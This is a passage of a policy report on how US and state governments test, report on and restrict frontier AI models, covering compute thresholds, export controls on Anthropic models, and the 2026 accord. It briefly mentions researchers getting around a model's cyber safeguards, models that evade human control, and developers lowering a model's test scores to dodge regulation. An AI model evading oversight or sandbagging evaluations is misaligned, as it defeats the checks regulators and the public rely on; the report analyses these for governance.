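Secret tests are hard to trust. ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models that same month, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. A commentator at Semafor objected that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but suspected that officials were hiding little, because the science of testing AI is still so young.

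NNSA has good reason to keep its indicators secret, since a published list would help people evade them, but that reason does not apply to everything else. Anthropic published the classifier's detection rate without revealing the indicators. CAISI could likewise publish which models it tested, what kind of danger it tested for and how long it had to test them, without releasing the test questions.

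CAISI and the proposed centre both risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. CAISI needs the companies' consent to see their models, so it has a reason not to annoy them. The centre would have even closer ties to the companies, since it would take their staff and money and give them a share in its governance. Such dependence could be acceptable for a technical body if another agency decided what happens to a dangerous model, but it would be a poor arrangement for a licensing authority.

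Politicians can also capture a testing body. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics fear this will politicise the findings or soften them for the industry's benefit. Others hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money. Either could happen, and it would be hard to tell which without published reports.

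The privacy objection is that a channel for reporting suspected terrorists could be used to watch everyone. The nuclear project avoided the most serious part of this risk by testing with artificial prompts, so Anthropic gave the government no users' conversations for the test. A live reporting channel would have to share users' conversations, and the false alarms about the Middle East show that it might report people who were only discussing the news. Hersman proposes the National Counterterrorism Center as a model because it has written rules for handling information about Americans. Those rules would help, as would a limit on how long the centre may keep a report that turns out to be harmless.

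### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The retaliation objection is that a company that opens itself to the government gives officials more power over it, which they may use in an unrelated dispute. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best available test of this.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the dispute reached a crisis over whether Claude could help shoot down an incoming nuclear missile.

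On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon made this official on 5 March (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the supply-chain label "attempted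 corporate murder" (Axios, *Former Trump official*, 2026).

The order also affected agencies that were not involved in the dispute. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and all its uses of the company's technology. Neither side appears to have announced since then whether the nuclear partnership survived. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June. At the time, the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning that frontier AI could soon speed up cyberattacks.

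Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. It had relied on two legal designations, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

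The Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for anything it had told NNSA or CAISI, and the dispute is not evidence that officials would misuse a report about a suspicious user. In June, despite the dispute, Anthropic was still working with the government to give cyberdefenders access to Mythos 5. OpenAI, by contrast, reached an agreement with the Pentagon that, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes prohibitions much like the ones Anthropic had asked for.

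But the dispute exposes a gap in Hersman's design. Her firewalls would control what officials do with shared information, so even perfect ones would not have helped Anthropic, whose trouble came from a disagreement over a contract. One agency also cannot promise good treatment on behalf of the others. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, invites companies to hand over models without safeguards. Yet Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that in September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

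A company considering such a partnership would probably want statutory protection, and even that may not be enough. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a petition in which Anthropic argues that Congress had already required the Pentagon to give the company notice and a chance to respond, and that the Secretary provided neither.

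## The 2023 executive order and its computing threshold

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The US government had earlier tried to compel companies to share what they knew. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first US attempt to place a formal safety duty on frontier model developers. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on the day he returned to office.

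### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other examples were powerful automated hacking and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which is sensible because users may find ways around them.

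The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the trained parameters, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire and use. The interim reporting requirements did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the order's definition did. The order did not directly require anyone to run a test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the reporting duty still put strong pressure on companies to test,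 because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

Nobody can test a model for dangerous skills before it is trained, so the order based its reporting duty on the amount of computing used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

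### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. One section lets the president demand information and reports, including for studies of industry's capabilities.

Commerce explained its use of this power in a Federal Register notice (2024). Makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies were developing the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The department said it also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries or non-state groups that might use models to develop weapons.

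This is a reasonable basis for asking about the supply of AI to the armed forces. The connection to a chatbot that might help a terrorist grow a virus is less direct, and a law written for AI would not have needed that connection. The power was also limited to collecting information. If a report had revealed a dangerous model, the reporting duty would not have let Commerce stop its release.

### Counting operations

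The case for measuring computation rests on research into how models improve with size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase its parameters, training data and training computation. Models that predict text better tend to have more skills, some of them dangerous.

The same paper is the source of a common estimate of training computation:

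operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model learns from. For each token, the computer does two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a useful example because the company published the figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so

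6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This is 38% of the general threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that size. Meta considered the model comparable to GPT-4 and let anyone download it, yet the order's general threshold did not cover it. (It was well above the European Union's line of 10²⁵.)

Heim and Koessler also give rough prices, assuming cheap rented chips and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. Scaling those prices in proportion gives these figures:

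| Training operations | Example | Approximate computing cost in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Threshold for biological models | $70,000 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Largest Llama 3 model | $27 million |
| 10²⁶ | General threshold | $70 million |

The general threshold therefore did not cover universities and small companies, but the biological one could have covered many of them. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biological threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation that general-purpose models do, and their capabilities depend more on data quality. There was also little research on whether more computation made them more capable. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model that researchers had estimated to be above the biological threshold, and of none that a company had officially reported as above the general one.

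### How the measure loses accuracy

As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more skilled model. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given skill each year, a skill that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take a quarter of that two years later, and developers would no longer have to report a model trained to that level. Distillation from a stronger model also lets a developer reach a given skill with less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

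Thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, ordinary models exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

Computation at run time creates a different problem. Since 2024, companies have sold models that reason at length before answering and often perform better the longer they reason. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in run-time computation improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. By this rule, the largest Llama 3 model would need only about four times as much computation per answer to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. In Ord's own example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ after a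 10,000-fold increase in run-time computation.

The rule is approximate. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and users pay for the extra computation each time they run the model. Ord finds that extra computation helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as some mathematics and programming. This suggests that training thresholds will become unreliable sooner for hacking than for laboratory biology, because a model can run a program to test it but cannot grow a virus to check its advice.

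A regulator could count run-time computation too, but the total depends on what each user does with the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual requests raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would catch more of the right models, though Ord admits it would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

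### Why defenders prefer a number known before training

The main defence of computing thresholds is practical. Regulating dangerous skills would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often discover these only after training or even after release. Developers do, however, plan the computation in advance, because they have to pay for it. A government that knows about a large training run before it starts can insist on protection against theft from the first day. If it waits for test results, someone may already have stolen the model.

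Heim and Koessler add that computation is hard to disguise. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model or its data. A developer trying to avoid regulation might be able to lower its model's score on a particular test, but training with less computation usually produces a weaker model.

They want regulators to use the threshold to choose which models to examine, and then to base safeguards on tests of dangerous skills rather than on computation. They call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk because it predicts errors, errors predict skills, and skills predict risk, but each link is imperfect. Ansari, who is more critical of the current rules, also thinks thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine.

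The order's threshold was defensible as a trigger for reporting alone, but it was probably too high. Commerce estimated that its permanent reporting system would take the new companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Reporting on a few harmless models is a small burden compared with the harm that missing a dangerous one could do. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have included the largest Llama 3 model.

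### The survey, the proposed rule and the Homeland Security report

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials learned anything new about weapons from them.

The Commerce Department did not propose a permanent rule until 11 September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the general threshold exceeded the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It left biological models to a separate survey. The proposed definition of training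 included later fine-tuning, whereas Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the main training run, partly because many companies repeatedly adjust the same model. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess within 180 days how AI might help people make CBRN weapons, and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it in June, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that AI could improve attackers' "ability to conceptualize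 and conduct CBRN attacks". Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) adds that access to laboratories remained an obstacle, but cloud laboratories might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes the proposals. The department wanted the government to write standard test questions for language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". It also suggested keeping some sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases, checking the identity of customers for high-risk tools, and training outside testers who had passed background checks or held security clearances. The problems it identified included companies' uneven access to weapons expertise and the lack of an overall legal framework for AI development.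 Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

The report identified much of the knowledge gap that Hersman described two years later. But it only made recommendations, and another part of government would have had to turn them into rules.

### Revocation

Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect mandatory reports and the main reason for finishing the Commerce rule. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with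 Anthropic and OpenAI also survived in revised form.

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in mid-2025, the order no longer required them to report the weapons-risk test results behind those decisions, although it had been designed to collect results of that kind.

A president can issue an executive order quickly because it needs only one signature, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. The survey went out in under three months, far sooner than a new statute could have required it. But companies had little reason to build a permanent reporting system for a duty that the next president might cancel. A final Commerce regulation would have been somewhat harder to undo, since an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons. A statute would have protected the duty more, because a president cannot revoke one. The June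 2026 order on frontier models is as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

The computing threshold, however, is poorly suited to permanent law. Biden's order sensibly told Commerce to update it regularly, and a statute could also allow for updates by making the duty to report permanent and letting an agency change which models it covers. If Congress had written 10²⁶ into law, companies might still be reporting by that number long after it had stopped being a good guide to which models were dangerous.

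## White House control over model releases in 2026

After scrapping Biden's reporting requirement, the Trump administration continued to oppose licensing AI models. But in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded another to delay a launch, although Congress had passed no law on such releases. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) calls the new attitude "custodial". These interventions were about hacking, but they are the best available guide to how the government might respond to a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

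### Early access without a licence

The change began with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), people have argued ever since about who should have access.

By late May the White House had drafted an order that would give officials up to 90 days with a new model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing after inviting AI executives. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, attributes the delay to objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says some industry officials wanted only 14 days. Trump signed a 30-day version on 2 June.

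Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be earlier than the public release that summaries often give as the endpoint.

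All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers would keep control over when they released a model. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so in June the government did not yet have a procedure for carrying out the policy.

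### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to the two models without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times (2026) reports from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

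The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and intended to block the models for all users. It offers no direct proof, but the official who spoke to Axios gave a reason that has little to do with nationality. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

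Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that such a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little that they could not get from other models.

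Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce does not appear to have published this evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests.

### Whether using a model is an export

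Anthropic received what trade lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement can take effect the same day because BIS does not have to write a new regulation first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip exports to Chinese customers that might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. But it had never used one to restrict something so broadly.

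Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

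The regulation is a poor fit for Lutnick's letter because it concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to all foreigners, regardless of nationality or ties to intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using this ground to impose such a broad restriction.

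Both grounds also require treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer crosses the border. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions, which are still on the BIS website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS does not yet have it.

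Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a user's questions is such a release, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

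Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's skills through distillation, so providing access releases the technology over time. The essay answers that a skilled person can similarly reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the program as a deemed export. This answer is good for ordinary users but weaker for a company that sends millions of questions, as Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing. However, Commerce could have restricted those companies without cutting off everyone else.

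The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted two entire models and did not name any controlled item that the models could help someone make.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology, and whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters did not need one. His explanation may be enough for the military-intelligence regulation, but it does not clearly answer the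 question about the act.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether they were lawful. BIS could therefore try the same approach again.

### How Anthropic regained access

On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed offline, but it returned first, presumably because officials could check who would use it. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5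 became available again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government more early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and computing power for official tests.

No law required these promises, but Lutnick described his department's role much as a licensing authority would. He wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

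A source told Axios that an agreed way to rate the severity of such a weakness might have prevented the export controls (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each weakness on how much it lets a user do beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it.

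### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While both Anthropic models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials believed a staged release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model.

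On 26 June OpenAI announced a preview for trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at about 20. Between then and the public launch on 9 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026).

It is unclear whether the government approved the launch. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and OpenAI described it the same way, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. The White House may be right in a legal sense, since no known order prevented OpenAI from launching earlier. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had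 "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the June order's voluntary process. A company told this by the head of an enforcement agency might reasonably doubt that it can refuse.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A coalition wrote to Trump on 9 September urging him to release the framework, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) published the letter.

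The hacking tests may need to be secret, like NNSA's nuclear indicators, but the procedure does not need to be. Outsiders cannot tell how officials choose trusted partners, whether a company can appeal, or what happens if it declines to take part. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, imagines an administration giving its own party, but not the other, early access to a powerful model before an election. It has no evidence that this has happened, but the public might never find out if it did.

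### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. (A White House statement in December lists SpaceX instead of xAI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord calls for four layers of control inside each company. These controls should cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, whereas the June order mentioned only hacking.

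The accord had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer of control | What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
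| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's commitments remain voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

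Dates mainly make the simple promises easier to check. A company can show that it has hired an auditor by 31 December, but it has not promised when the auditor will finish. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may not learn what they find. To judge weapons-related risks, the auditors would also need specialists in biology and chemistry, some perhaps with security clearances. The December commitments do not mention this.

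The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It is also building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and bypassed safeguards. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

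### The arguments over case-by-case control

The best argument for the administration's approach is that it is fast. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws is dangerous as soon as attackers can use it, and officials acted within three days of Fable 5's launch. By contrast, the permanent reporting rule proposed under Biden never took effect. Officials also ended the restrictions fairly quickly once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

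Many of the critics accept government control over releases. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process, and Transformer agrees that companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. But they object that officials acted without agreed thresholds and after customers had started using the model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Such a law could still let officials act within days if it required them to give their evidence to a judge soon afterwards.

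The charge of favouritism is harder to judge. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. The government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but gave Anthropic a binding order after its launch. However, Anthropic had reportedly refused a request to pause, which would explain the difference without hostility. The government also restrained OpenAI. The available evidence does not show that Commerce was punishing Anthropic. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test.

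Critics also worry about American competitiveness. The 18-day shutdown probably did little lasting damage on its own, but customers, especially foreign ones, may hesitate to depend on a product that the government can withdraw in an evening. Chatham House reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. The directive also cut off cyberdefenders in allied countries, who might otherwise have used the model to protect systems that Americans rely on.

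### Whether the system would work for biology

Hersman expects the next crisis of this kind to involve biology. The June order might not cover the model that causes it, because the NSA's director designates models by their hacking skills alone. The most capable general-purpose models are often strong in both hacking and biology, so the hacking tests might catch some of them, but they would probably miss a specialised biological model. The order also names no role for the health department or the Energy Department, although Energy Department experts helped build the nuclear classifier.

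A 30-day head start is useful against hacking because defenders can repair many flaws in a month. It is too short to protect a population against a biological attack, because a new vaccine takes months at best and scientists cannot easily prepare one for a virus that an attacker has not yet designed. Officials could use the 30 days to test a model's safeguards, but they would not have time for laboratory trials. Active Site's took eight weeks, not counting preparation. If a biological model were dangerous, the government might have to restrict access indefinitely, and its choice of trusted partners would then determine which scientists could use the model.

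The facts would also be harder to establish. In June, Anthropic could give weaker models the same task and see whether they found the same flaws. Checking a dangerous biological protocol is harder, and trying it out could be illegal. The proposed scale for judging weaknesses in safeguards has the same problem. Its first criterion is how much a user gains beyond existing tools, and biologists have found this uplift hard to measure. Officials would have to act on expert judgment, and a company that disagreed would have trouble proving them wrong.

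Export law might be easier to apply to biology in one respect, because Commerce already uses is-informed letters for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. That would be a more natural basis for restricting a biological model than the military-intelligence regulation was for Fable 5. Rozenshtein's theory might also apply if a model explained how to produce a controlled pathogen.

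But export controls target foreigners, and an attacker may be American, like the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, a similar order about a biological model would leave American users with full access.

Officials have started to consider risks other than hacking. In October the task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on biosecurity and dual-use applications as well as cybersecurity. Trump could amend the June order without Congress to add biological tests and name an agency qualified to run them. Access under the order would still be voluntary, so a company could decline the tests unless Congress made them compulsory.

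## Laws in force in California, New York and the European Union

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers frontier models and CBRN risks. Compliance is mandatory, unlike the tests in Trump's June 2026 order, which companies can decline. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, while New York's begin in January 2027. None of the three laws requires a company to get official permission before releasing a model.

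### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure and would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from CBRN weapons. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of large computing clusters would also have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down a training run. Amendments then before the committee included outside audits from 2028 and a Board of Frontier Models to oversee a new state regulator.

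Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a weaker successor to the vetoed bill that tried to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, less than nine months after its introduction. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

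Legislators had narrowed SB 53 to win over its opponents. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations each year, the first by 1 January 2027. The loss of that power was significant because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, and such thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. Newsom's objection about smaller, specialised models also applies to SB 53.

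An earlier draft of the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law is broader because it lowers the first figure to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

### What SB 53 requires

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most duties apply only to large developers.

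AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade human control.

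The act does not define "expert-level". It also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion fits the concept of uplift but is harder to apply when a model combines scattered public facts. A court might have to decide whether a plan assembled from forty papers was already available in a similar form.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things:

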